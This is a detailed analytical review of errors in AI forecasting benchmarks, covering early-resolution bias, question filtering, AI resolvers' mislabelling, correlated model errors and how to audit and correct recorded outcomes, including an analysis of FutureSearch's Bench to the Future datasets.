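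Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a later dataset of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10 per cent. These shares are large enough to affect a score. A model that gave an early Yes a probability of 0.2 would have a squared error of 0.64, while one that inferred the answer from the dates would have an error of zero. If that happened on 3.8 per cent of questions, it would lower the second model's average squared error by 0.024 relative to the first's, and at 10 per cent by 0.064.

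Whether models exploit the clue is less certain. To do so, they have to realise that they are taking a backtest and guess roughly when it was assembled, and builders often hide this by putting a false date in the prompt, as Bosse and colleagues did. A model trained on resolved questions could also pick up the pattern without reasoning about dates. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on several question sets, without giving it any news articles. On questions that other researchers had generated from later news reports, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On Metaculus and Manifold questions, it was right only 55 and 59 per cent of the time. The news-based questions are affected more severely by the same selection, because reporters write about things that happen. These questions can be very specific, such as whether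 someone would find a body in a trash can on a named block in Detroit.

Early Yes outcomes distort results even if no model notices the clue, just as they can on a live benchmark. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* simulated 100,000 events and found that even a forecaster who knew each exact probability appeared to forecast too low until the last deadline had passed. In the study's Metaculus data, including the 35 early events raised the observed frequency of Yes, given the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. A backtest with this flaw would hide part of language models' tendency to overestimate the chance of Yes.

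The remedy is Paleka and colleagues' rule that every possible answer must be verifiable by the time of the evaluation. Under this rule, the Queen Elizabeth question would become usable after her hundredth birthday in April 2026 and the Sudan question in 2036, so the data would include both early and late outcomes. Bosse and colleagues' question set satisfies the rule because its questions had to resolve by 31 December 2025 and the resolver started work in mid-January.

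The rule removes a fairly small share of resolved questions, 1.7 per cent of the Metaculus sample and roughly 4 to 10 per cent of the two datasets that Paleka and colleagues checked. It has a larger effect on which types of question remain. A clean backtest needs events from after the model's training data end, and Paleka and colleagues show that this window has been shrinking, as developers train on more recent data and replace their models sooner. If the window is five months long, the rule excludes every question with a longer deadline, including those that have already resolved. The backtest then measures only short-range forecasting, and skill at that may not carry over to longer ranges. The smaller sample also makes every comparison noisier.

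Builders can avoid some of this loss by asking about scheduled events. A GDP release or a central bank decision has a fixed date, so a question about it can't enter the data early. FABench takes many of its questions from calendars published before the forecast date and sets their thresholds by a fixed rule. For unscheduled events, *Surprisingly-early bias* recommends asking for a probability for each period instead of one for the whole span. If a forecaster gave a separate probability of a Sudanese civil war for each year to 2035, the forecast for 2023 could be scored as soon as that year ended.

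## Filtering questions before they are scored

Bosse and colleagues checked questions by hand and found two that failed because the sources they named never published the figures needed to answer them. A careful reader could have found this before anyone made a forecast. Benchmark builders try to remove such questions early, using trading data, language models and manual review. Each method misses some faults, and strict filtering also changes what the benchmark measures.

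### Cleaning up a large scrape

Halawi and colleagues scraped 48,754 questions, many of which were personal, vague or of interest to very few people. Over 80 per cent of the recent ones came from Manifold and Polymarket. The researchers had GPT-3.5 flag anything that did not sound like a yes-or-no forecasting question. Their prompt gave examples to flag, including "Will I finish my homework tonight?" and "Heads or tails", and told the model to mark doubtful cases "ok". They then read through the rest and removed questions with little trading or few forecasts, as well as any ill-defined ones that GPT-3.5 had missed.

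The prompt included the question but not its resolution criteria. A model that sees only the headline can catch joke questions and homework questions, but it would probably pass "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", which was flawed because its criteria never defined a suit. The manual review had to catch that kind of fault, and Halawi and colleagues describe that review only in general terms.

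Most of the removed questions came from platforms with many casual questions. The scrape contained 20,319 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, and the final dataset contained 1,725. For Good Judgment Open, the count went from 1,168 to 1,005. These counts only approximate the share of questions that passed the filter, because the researchers also split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones and discarded questions that opened before their training cut-off date and closed after it.

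Because all these questions had already resolved, filtering them by trading volume can favour one outcome. A market on a minister's resignation may attract few traders until rumours start. A benchmark builder who later applies a minimum volume is therefore more likely to keep that market if the minister resigned, which favours Yes outcomes. Using the volume on the forecast date would avoid this bias.

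### Choosing popular markets

ForecastBench avoids the problem by filtering questions while they are still open. Every night its software drops resolved, invalid and low-quality questions from the question bank, using GPT-4o mini to assess quality. Karger and colleagues also prefer heavily traded markets. They sample equally from each source and, as far as possible, from each subject within a source, which limits the influence of topics that are common on any one platform.

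Sampling equally from each source gives small sources a lot of weight. The original question bank had 18 questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and 915 from Polymarket. If 500 single questions were split equally among nine sources, each would supply about 56, so a round would include every RAND question but only about one in 16 of Polymarket's. A badly worded RAND question could therefore appear in every round until it resolved.

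Heavy trading is a reasonable sign that a question interests people other than its author, but it is a poor test of whether the question is clearly worded. The contract on Strategy's bitcoin sale had $301 million in trading volume, and the Zelensky suit market was also one of Polymarket's larger ones. Disputes can themselves increase trading, as holders rush to sell and others bet on the ruling. Filtering by volume late in a market's life might therefore favor questions with ambiguous criteria.

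*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, another live benchmark that uses popularity to select questions. It adds 20 prediction-market events a day, also considering their diversity and how often they recur. One event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship. The paper's 1,367 resolved events contained 72,136 markets, an average of about 53 each, so a single badly worded event could affect dozens of labels.

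*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, which each day selects 30 questions by trading volume from events due to resolve the next day. The paper describes another benchmark, FutureX, as using a wider range of websites and looking up to a week ahead. Such short windows leave little time for a source to disappear or a premise to fail, which should reduce annulments, but they test only very short-range forecasting.

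### Separate checks by AI agents

Bosse and colleagues could be stricter because their system generates its own questions and can always generate more. It produced 14,073 candidate questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. Agents with web search then assessed each one in four ways.

| Check | What the agent assessed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgement should improve a forecast | "great", the top of four grades |
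| Ambiguity | Definitions, dates, time zones, thresholds and loopholes | "great" |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the source and read the answer from it | "very certainly yes", meaning above 95 per cent |
| Triviality | The probability of a Yes | None in the end |

Bosse and colleagues planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2 or above 98 per cent, but kept them because there were so few. After applying the other three checks, they grouped questions with similar text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for duplicates within each group. That left 1,499 questions.

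Removing duplicates prevents one resolver mistake from counting several times, but different questions can still depend on the same event. One remaining question asked whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission, and another asked whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE spacecraft, so a single launch could settle both.

The resolvability check is unusually demanding because the agent has to open the source, report its current value and confirm that any column named in the criteria exists. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a less demanding check, in which a language model judges whether each question is objectively resolvable, meaningful and safe to publish. Questions that fail on any of these criteria are removed. The model has no web search, so it can detect an undefined term but not a missing web page.

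Questions that pass the stricter checks can still be settled before forecasting begins. The checks ran in late September and early October 2025, but the forecasting agents did not start their research until 21 October. One question asked whether the US government would have a shutdown of at least five consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December. A shutdown had begun on 1 October and was still under way on the 21st. Unless the full criteria excluded a shutdown already in progress, the answer was known before the first forecast, so the question had a correct label but no longer tested forecasting. A second check just before forecasting begins would catch such cases.

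The quality check also passed many questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Bosse and colleagues noticed afterwards that these almost always resolved No.

Outside human forecasters hired for the paper rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2 per cent. They gave 16.8 per cent a "soft reject", for questions that could resolve but were trivial or uninteresting, and 8.1 per cent a "hard reject", for ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions that were unlikely to resolve successfully. The number accepted was almost certainly 112, which fits both the percentage and the total. The paper gives it as 122, which would be 82 per cent of 149 and would bring the total to 159.

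People rejected a quarter of the questions that AI agents had given top marks. The 12 hard rejects correspond to about 120 questions in the full set, but the sample is small, and the true share of hard rejects could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 per cent. This is consistent with the hand check, in which only 3 of 100 questions needed annulment, because a loophole in the wording causes trouble only if events trigger it. Experts reading a question in advance should therefore find more faults than a resolver encounters later.

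Bosse and colleagues report no expert ratings for the candidate questions that failed the AI checks, so readers cannot tell how much the checks improved the question set or how many good questions they discarded. Experts could assess both with modest effort by rating a shuffled mix of passed and failed candidates.

### Questions written from the answer

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a set of training questions called OpenForesight from news articles. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. It took the short answers from the text, reversing the usual order in which a question is written before its answer is known. A different model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked and edited the questions.

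| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Forward-looking, with a clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Hints at the answer removed | 150,500 |
| Numeric answers removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Most of the questions that failed the first check had an article that did not clearly support the stated answer, so this step removes doubtful labels as well as bad wording. The editing step is meant to remove answers that appear in the question's own text, which happened in more than 40 per cent of the selected questions. Llama rewrote the passages that gave the answer away, and a search for the exact answer caught most of those it missed, though such a search would not find a paraphrase.

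Chandak and colleagues tested the finished set by giving another model, Qwen3-32B, each question along with its source article. It answered 95 per cent correctly, which shows that the labels match the articles. The test would not reveal an error in an article, or an event that had become public before the article appeared. The researchers acknowledge that late reporting makes some questions easier to "predict".

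The paper also tests whether filtering helps. A small model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 from which only the hints had been removed. The 10,000 all came from *Forbes*, so the choice of source may explain part of the difference. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, attributes the harm from unfiltered questions to shortcuts that the model learned. The experiment is good evidence for removing hints, but weaker evidence of how many wrong labels the filters catch.

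Later checks cannot add questions that were never written. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Before the closure, someone might reasonably have asked about its third-quarter revenue, and the answer would have been zero. But newspapers write little about a company that no longer exists, so a system that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to include this one.

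### What strict filters leave out

Halawi and colleagues kept 11 per cent of the questions they scraped, Bosse and colleagues kept 11 per cent of their candidates, and Chandak and colleagues kept 7 per cent. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) cut about 10,000 platform questions to roughly 700 by removing thinly traded markets and having a language model sort the rest by topic. The remaining set needed a second pass because it included a question about whether a particular user would be active on Manifold again. Not all of these cuts concern quality, and a set that keeps about a tenth of its candidates can easily differ from the original in other ways.

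In OpenForesight, removing questions with numeric answers eliminated 59 per cent of those left at that stage. Excluding them avoids arguments over revised figures and near misses, and names are easier to grade than numbers. It also means the dataset does not train a model to predict inflation, casualties or the size of a majority.

Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing agents that a person should be able to verify each answer in about ten minutes and that a source must exist by 31 December. These rules favour events with clear public records. Regulatory and policy actions became the largest topic, with 22.5 per cent of the questions. Such rules tend to exclude questions about secret weapons programmes, slow social changes and whether a policy worked, all of which matter to people who use forecasts.

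When an important event is hard to define, the writing agents may substitute a measurable sign of it. Their instructions suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Almost any resolver could label the new question correctly, but it is about a different event. It might resolve No if there were a naval blockade, and it would resolve Yes after an exchange of missiles that both sides quickly ended.

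Making questions harder can also make their labels less reliable. Under the same instructions, agents should set numeric thresholds where the outcome is most uncertain, ideally with a forecast between 30 and 70 per cent. This prevents easy questions but puts the threshold close to the likely result, so a small revision to the result can reverse the label.

Stricter filtering also reduces statistical power when the collection of questions is fixed. Suppose a filter halves the rate of randomly swapped labels from 2 to 1 per cent but discards half the questions. The expected gap between two calibrated forecasters grows by about 4 per cent, while the standard error grows by about 41 per cent. The comparison becomes less reliable, unless the errors removed were one-sided or favoured one forecaster. Builders who generate their own questions can replace the discarded ones, so their main drawback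 is losing subjects whose questions are hard to resolve cleanly.

Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. A benchmark's builders could test this by keeping a second set of important but messy questions and paying experts to resolve them. If systems ranked similarly on both sets, the strict filter would be doing little harm.

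### Filters that depend on the outcome

Filtering questions after their outcomes are known can select them by how they turned out, even when the builder only wants to remove bad questions. Fixing the filter before the outcomes are known prevents this, though the filter can still make the benchmark narrow.

Chandak and colleagues filtered the test set for their forecasting model. From 1,000 questions, they kept the 85 per cent that Grok 4.1 Fast could answer correctly using web search. Date checks and a manual review later reduced the set to 302. The search step should remove many wrong labels, since Grok would often find an answer that differs from the label. It also removes questions about real events that left little trace online, and keeps errors that many websites repeat.

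*FOReCAst* (2025) keeps Metaculus questions with a definite resolution and at least 100 forecasts, then removes those whose outcomes depended on "arbitrary or uncontrollable factors". Judging this in hindsight is risky because removing upsets rewards overconfidence. If a favourite loses an election after a sudden illness, for example, the outcome looks arbitrary, but nobody would think of removing the question if the favourite had won.

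Filtering by market price can introduce the opposite bias. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) selects resolved Polymarket events partly by the probability the market gave to the outcome that occurred, to exclude events that were already nearly certain. Such a rule can keep upsets while dropping the expected outcomes. Suppose 1,000 markets correctly price an event at 97 per cent, and 970 of the events happen. If a builder drops every question whose actual outcome was priced above 95 per cent, only the 30 upsets remain. A forecaster who correctly said 0.97 throughout would get a Brier score of 0.94 on those questions. Dropping all 1,000 questions regardless of outcome would avoid the bias.

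Removing easy questions, as *FutureSim* (2026) does, is safe if the builder judges difficulty without using the outcomes. Filtering by a model's scores concentrates label errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong and, judged against the true outcomes, a strong model's forecasts are on the wrong side of 50 per cent for 15 per cent of questions. The model will appear to miss 147 of the 980 correctly labelled questions and 17 of the 20 mislabelled ones. A benchmark made from those 164 apparent misses has a label error rate of 10 per cent instead of 2. The benchmark is also unfair to the model used for filtering, because it leaves out the questions that model appeared to get right.

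The same concern applies to filters that look for leaked answers. *OracleProto* (2026) distinguishes systems that screen web pages without knowing the answer from systems that use the answer. AIA Forecaster uses the answer: an AI judge reads each finished forecast together with the resolution, and the researchers remove the responses it flags. This could remove good forecasts that involved no leak, because a confident correct forecast may look more suspicious than a confident wrong one.

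A backtest can use only resolved questions, so some filters have to run after the questions resolve. These filters can still rely on information from before the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* used platform questions only if they resolved between May and mid-August 2024 and were originally due to resolve in that period, which excluded questions that had resolved early. When reviewers judge wording, builders can show them the question and criteria but hide the outcome and all forecasts. Publishing the rejected questions with the reasons would let others check whether the removals favoured anyone.

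## Auditing recorded outcomes

Filters remove questions that look likely to be resolved incorrectly. To find out how many of the remaining labels are wrong, someone has to resolve questions a second time and compare the answers. FutureSearch paid an expert forecaster to do this for 100 of its machine-written questions. The 2 per cent rate of swapped labels used in most of the earlier calculations comes from that check.

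### A hundred questions resolved twice

The AI resolver ran from 15 to 22 January 2026, at least two weeks after the last deadline. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini 3 Pro agents on each of the 1,499 questions, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. The agents' answers differed on 131 questions, which went to the Claude Opus 4.5 tiebreaker. Its answer matched the Gemini majority's 74 per cent of the time and replaced it on roughly 30 questions. The final labels were 436 Yes and 1,058 No, with five annulments.

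The published prompt is meant to make mistakes easy to find. The agent must read the criteria literally, list every search word for word, and write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. In a separate field, the agent must suppose that its reasoning contains one subtle mistake and say where it might be.

The expert then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, with some AI assistance. Each question took 13 minutes on average, and the hardest took up to 55 minutes.

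| Expert's answer | Resolver's label | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | the same | 95 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Annul | annulled | 1 |
| Annul | Yes or No | 2 |

Four of the 100 labels in the sample were wrong, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. The estimate is above 4 per cent because they used a uniform prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely before looking at the data. This has the same effect on the estimate as adding one wrong label and one right label to the sample, which gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9 per cent. Three questions needed annulment, and the same method puts the rate of such questions at (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9 per cent.

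The 4.9 per cent measures the resolver and the 3.9 per cent measures the questions, but both include the two missed annulments, so adding them would be a mistake. In total, five of the 100 questions either had a swapped label or needed annulment.

Separating the resolver's errors by type is more useful because they need different treatment. A builder can correct a swapped label and keep the question, but has to delete a question that should have been annulled. With the same prior, the estimated rate of swapped labels is 2.9 per cent, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.0 per cent, which would be 9 to 105 swapped labels in the full set. The estimated rate of missed annulments is the same because the expert also found two of those.

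The resolver was much worse at annulling questions than at choosing between Yes and No. In a sample of 99 questions that it did not annul, two should have been annulled, which suggests about 30 misses in the full set. It annulled five, so it probably caught only about one in seven of the questions that should have been annulled. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini, but their prompt may have contributed. They instruct the agent to resolve the question as True or False and mention annulment only in the later fields, where the agent defends its answer and lists possible weaknesses. Adding "annul" as a third permitted answer would be easy to test.

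The expert can also be wrong. If a careful person makes a mistake on one question in 100, an audit of 100 questions will count about one correct resolution as an error, which matters when the audit finds only four errors in total. Having a second person recheck every disagreement would remove most of these false alarms with little extra work. It would not catch cases where the expert and the resolver made the same mistake, which are more likely if the expert relies on similar AI tools.

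Error rates also depend on the subject. When Kota had three cheaper models resolve Kalshi questions, accuracy was above 92 per cent for sports and finance but below 67 per cent for cryptocurrency and companies. The best method, a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence, was right 83.4 per cent of the time overall. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that in a study by Chainlink Labs, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 89.3 per cent of Polymarket questions and 99.7 per cent of sports questions. FutureSearch's error rate comes from a set dominated by policy, diplomacy and economics, so it should not be applied to a benchmark made up mostly of sports questions.

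The survey also gives an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for the people who propose outcomes to UMA, the protocol Polymarket uses to resolve markets. That figure is probably too high. A proposal that nobody disputes becomes the official result, and Kota puts the disputed share at about 1.5 per cent. If accuracy was measured against official results, undisputed mistakes would have counted as correct.

Bosse and colleagues offer the models' forecasting scores as indirect evidence that the question set works. Newer and larger models did better, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.149 for GPT-5, 0.155 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.165 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions. The spread in scores is mildly reassuring, because a very high rate of random errors would have pushed them closer together. The resampling adds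 little evidence that the labels are correct, because each resampled question keeps its original label.

### How the agents made mistakes

According to Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept the short text previews in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini looked at the page as it stood in January, saw a "last updated" date inside the window and resolved the question. That date shows that someone edited the page, but not what they added. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that the current page could not settle the question or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

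Other mistakes occurred because the agents could not reach the information they needed. Most of the AI research tools the researchers had tried could not fill in forms, use a site's own search box or load content that appears only after a click. The tools also had trouble extracting particular values from long PDFs. These limits often do no harm because other websites repeat the same facts, but the agents sometimes misread those secondary accounts.

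The question about Venezuela-related sanctions combined several of these problems. The Gemini agents got it wrong after finding no news of new names. Answering it reliably requires searching the database of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control and counting the additions made under the two executive orders named in the question.

How much an empty search proves depends on how likely a report would have been. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an event happened, and that a search would find a report of it with probability r. If the search finds nothing, the probability that it happened anyway is

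0.3(1 − r) / (0.3(1 − r) + 0.7).

For a US attack on Greenland, r is practically 1. Even at 0.99, the chance that an empty search has missed the event is only 0.4 per cent. For a handful of names on a sanctions list, r might be 0.5, and a No based on an empty search would then be wrong about 18 per cent of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* makes the same point about obscure bureaucratic events. If resolvers recorded whether they opened the official list and found too few names or merely found no news, auditors could start with the labels based on missing news.

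### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

The three Gemini agents agreed on 1,368 questions, or 91 per cent. If their mistakes were independent and each agent erred 5 per cent of the time, all three would agree on a wrong answer for only about one question in 8,000.

The hand check makes it hard to believe that every unanimous label was right. If they all were, the errors would all lie among the 131 disputed questions. A 4 per cent error rate means about 60 wrong labels, so Opus would have left nearly half of the disputed questions wrong. The low end of the interval, about 24 wrong labels, would be easier to reconcile with perfect unanimous labels. But the Gemini agents never annulled anything, so they probably agreed on a wrong answer to most of the questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues could settle the matter by reporting how many of the four known errors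 were in unanimous labels.

Some of the agreement came from the shared prompt. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed with each other on 70 questions. The third agent, which used the same model with a different prompt, disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102, over 40 per cent more. Running more identical copies mostly shows how much an answer varies by chance, because a misleading snippet or an unreachable database affects every copy in the same way.

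Outside forecasting, a language model's repeated answers can agree and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question in every run. In 77 per cent of cases on the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong. Consistent answers were right more often than inconsistent ones, but the relationship was weak. Resolving a past event with web access is much easier than answering these questions without it, so unanimous resolvers should be right far more often.

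Using different models helps, but less than using the same number of independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to share wrong answers when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Better resolvers will make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may catch a smaller share of them.

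Agreement between models is still useful for deciding which questions people should check. Kota found that models from three different developers agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the 1,189 questions, and that 97.87 per cent of those answers were right, which leaves about 12 errors. Having people check the other 630 or so questions would take about 137 hours at FutureSearch's pace, compared with 258 hours for the whole set. Builders who do this should still have someone check a random sample of the unanimous answers, since errors among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

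### How large an audit needs to be

FutureSearch's audit took about 22 hours and left an interval more than eight percentage points wide. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin w, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

questions. If the error rate is 4 per cent and the margin is 2 points, n is about 370, which takes 80 hours at 13 minutes each.

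If the auditor only wants the error rate of one finite set of N questions, the required sample size falls from n to n/(1 + (n − 1)/N). This is because each question checked leaves one fewer to estimate.

| Margin around 4% | Questions, very large set | Hours | Questions, set of 1,499 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 93 | 20 | 87 | 19 |
| ±2 points | 369 | 80 | 297 | 64 |
| ±1 point | 1,476 | 320 | 744 | 161 |

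Checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, or two months of full-time work for one person. An organisation that runs a major benchmark could manage this, and it would get corrected labels as well as an error rate. An audit of 370 questions is a better use of time if the builder plans to reuse the same resolver on later question sets, because the estimated error rate is also informative about those sets. Changing the resolver's model or prompt would require a new audit.

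Even a sample of 370 questions gives only a rough estimate of how common each type of error is. If 2 per cent of labels are swapped and another 2 per cent are missed annulments, the auditor should find about seven of each, and each rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Separate rates for false Yes and false No labels would be even less precise, but the methods for correcting scores require them when errors are mostly in one direction.

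The auditor should draw the sample at random before seeing any results and resolve each question before looking at the recorded label, the resolver's explanation or the forecasts. Otherwise, a persuasive explanation could lead the auditor to repeat the resolver's mistake. Once the auditor has recorded an answer, comparing it with the explanation usually shows which step went wrong.

### Using forecasts to choose which labels to check

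A random audit spends most of its time on labels that are right. Forecasts can point to the doubtful ones. Suppose an event had a true chance p of happening, every label has the same chance ε of being swapped, and the recorded label is No. There are two ways to get that label. Either the event happened and the resolver got it wrong, with probability pε, or it did not happen and the resolver got it right, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). The chance that the label is wrong is therefore

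pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

With ε at 0.02, the results are as follows.

| True chance of Yes | Chance that a No label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% |
| 0.95 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 67% |

If one in 50 labels is swapped, an auditor who checks a random sample will find errors at about that rate. An auditor who checks only No labels on events that had a 0.95 chance of happening will find errors in more than one in four. The same is true for Yes labels on events that had a 0.05 chance.

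Real forecasts are less informative than true probabilities. If events that a model gives a 0.95 chance happen only 85 per cent of the time, a No label on one of them has about a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, rather than the 28 per cent implied by taking the forecast at face value. Language models tend to overestimate the chance of Yes, so a No after a confident Yes forecast is less suspicious than the forecast suggests, and a Yes after a confident No forecast is more so. An auditor can correct for this by replacing each forecast with how often questions with similar forecasts resolved Yes, ideally measured on different questions.

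Researchers have used the same idea on other kinds of test data for years. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) sorted items by the probability a trained model gave to the recorded label, lowest first. Checking items in that order found errors more efficiently than more complicated methods did. The equivalent in forecasting is to sort questions by log score, worst first. Chong and colleagues also found that realistic human mistakes are harder to detect this way than artificial random ones, because people tend to mislabel items that also confuse models.

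*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 multiple-choice and preference items to find mislabelled ones. On a sound item, stronger models should be more likely to match the recorded answer. If they are less likely to match it, the recorded answer is probably wrong. Of the items this test flagged, 81 per cent were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent were mislabelled, leaving aside those with no clear answer. Another language model, GPT-5.4, made most of the judgements behind these percentages, so they depend on its accuracy.

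When a strong model misses a factual question, either the model or the label is wrong. In a forecasting benchmark, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes give a 5 per cent probability to an event that then happens, so a surprising label may still be correct. It is a reason to check the question, but only evidence about the event can justify changing the label.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, shows how to organise the checking. The audit flagged 1,140 questions because models disagreed with the recorded answers. An AI system with access to authoritative sources then examined 998 of them and judged 23.8 per cent to be mislabelled. Two people checked 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were mistakes by the AI system and two could not be settled with the available evidence. The paper warns that the 23.8 per cent applies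 only to the flagged questions that were examined, not to the whole benchmark.

Reviewers also need an option other than "right" and "wrong". *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used disagreement between models and human labels to find suspect items in fact-checking datasets. The researchers corrected the clear errors and moved the ambiguous items into a separate collection. A forecasting audit can likewise correct swapped labels and annul questions that have no defensible answer.

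### The wrong labels that surprise nobody

Auditors who check only surprising labels will correct wrong labels that contradict the forecast but miss those that agree with it. The remaining errors all make the forecaster look better than it is.

The size of this effect depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a model gives the likelier outcome a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 questions, and that outcome occurs 900 times. The model's true Brier score is then 0.090. If 20 labels are flipped at random, about 18 of them will wrongly record the less likely outcome. If the resolver tends to favor the same outcomes as the model, perhaps only ten of the 20 wrong labels will do so, and the other ten will record the likelier outcome when it did not occur.

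| Labels used for scoring | Random errors | Half the errors agree with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| As recorded | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| Only surprising labels corrected | 0.088 | 0.082 |

When the errors are random, the partial correction improves the score, from 0.013 too high to less than 0.002 too low. When half the errors agree with the forecast, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the recorded score happens to be right and the correction makes it 0.008 too low. This second pattern is plausible whenever the same model both forecasts and resolves the questions, as Gemini 3 Pro did for FutureSearch.

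A similar bias can arise even if no labels are swapped. Reviewers who study only surprising outcomes will find loopholes in the wording of some of those questions and annul them. This removes some of the forecaster's worst scores, while equally flawed questions with expected outcomes stay in the set.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unsurprising labels too, and to give each error in it extra weight. In the second column of the table, 100 labels are surprising and 900 are not. The auditor checks all 100, plus a random 300 of the 900. Every error in the random sample then stands for three in the full set. If the sample contains three wrong labels, correcting each one raises the squared error by 0.8, from 0.01 to 0.81. The estimated score therefore rises by

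3 × 3 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.007,

from 0.082 to 0.089, which is close to the truth. In general, the auditor divides each correction by the probability that the question had of being checked, adds up the results and divides by the total number of questions. The estimate is right on average whatever the pattern of errors, as long as every question had some chance of selection.

Sampling error could easily move this estimate by 0.004 in either direction. Even if the sample of 300 contained no errors, up to about 1 per cent of the unsurprising labels could still be wrong, enough to shift the score by 0.007. The two checks together would take about 87 hours, slightly longer than a random audit of 370 questions, but would correct far more labels.

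If auditors check only the labels to which one company's model gave a low probability, that model gains an advantage over its competitors, because errors that lowered only the competitors' scores go unchecked. Combining forecasts from several developers' models reduces the problem, but different models often make similar forecasts, so the random sample is still necessary.

### What happened to the labels in Bench to the Future 2

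FutureSearch reused the audited questions in its benchmark BTF-2. In their April 2026 paper, Liptay and colleagues describe reducing the 1,499 questions to 1,417 by removing any with ambiguous criteria, a "risk of incorrect resolution" or an outcome that people could have known before the question was posed. They do not report changing any labels or say what happened to the four questions that the expert had found wrong.

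FutureSearch reports 385 Yes and 1,027 No labels in BTF-2 after filtering, down from 436 and 1,058. If nobody changed a label, the filter removed 51 Yes questions (12 per cent) and 31 No questions (3 per cent). Correcting some labels from Yes to No could produce the same counts. But if the filter removed both outcomes at the same rate, it would take about 27 such corrections to produce them. That is nearly twice the number of false Yes labels estimated for the whole set from the hand check.

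More likely, many of the removed questions had already been settled when the forecasters started work, since events that have already happened produce Yes labels. The scores support this. Gemini 3 Pro's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.134 on the full set and 0.138 on the 1,417 questions that remained after filtering. For the average to rise by that much, the removed questions must have had an average squared error of only about 0.06, which means they were easy for the model. Removing many wrong labels would normally have improved its score, so the filter probably removed more questions with known answers than mislabelled ones.

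The Yes and No counts add up to 1,412, five short of the 1,417 questions. FutureSearch gives the share of Yes labels as 27.3 per cent, which is also correct for 1,412 questions, but for 1,417 it would be 27.2. The missing five may be questions that the resolver annulled and that were left in the file without an outcome. Or five rows may be incomplete, since FutureSearch says that 1,412 rows have substantive research summaries. Neither explanation fits easily with the paper, which reports Brier scores on all 1,417 questions and would have needed an outcome for each. Anyone who downloads the file can look for the blanks. Five questions could change a Brier score by at most 0.0035, and probably by much less.

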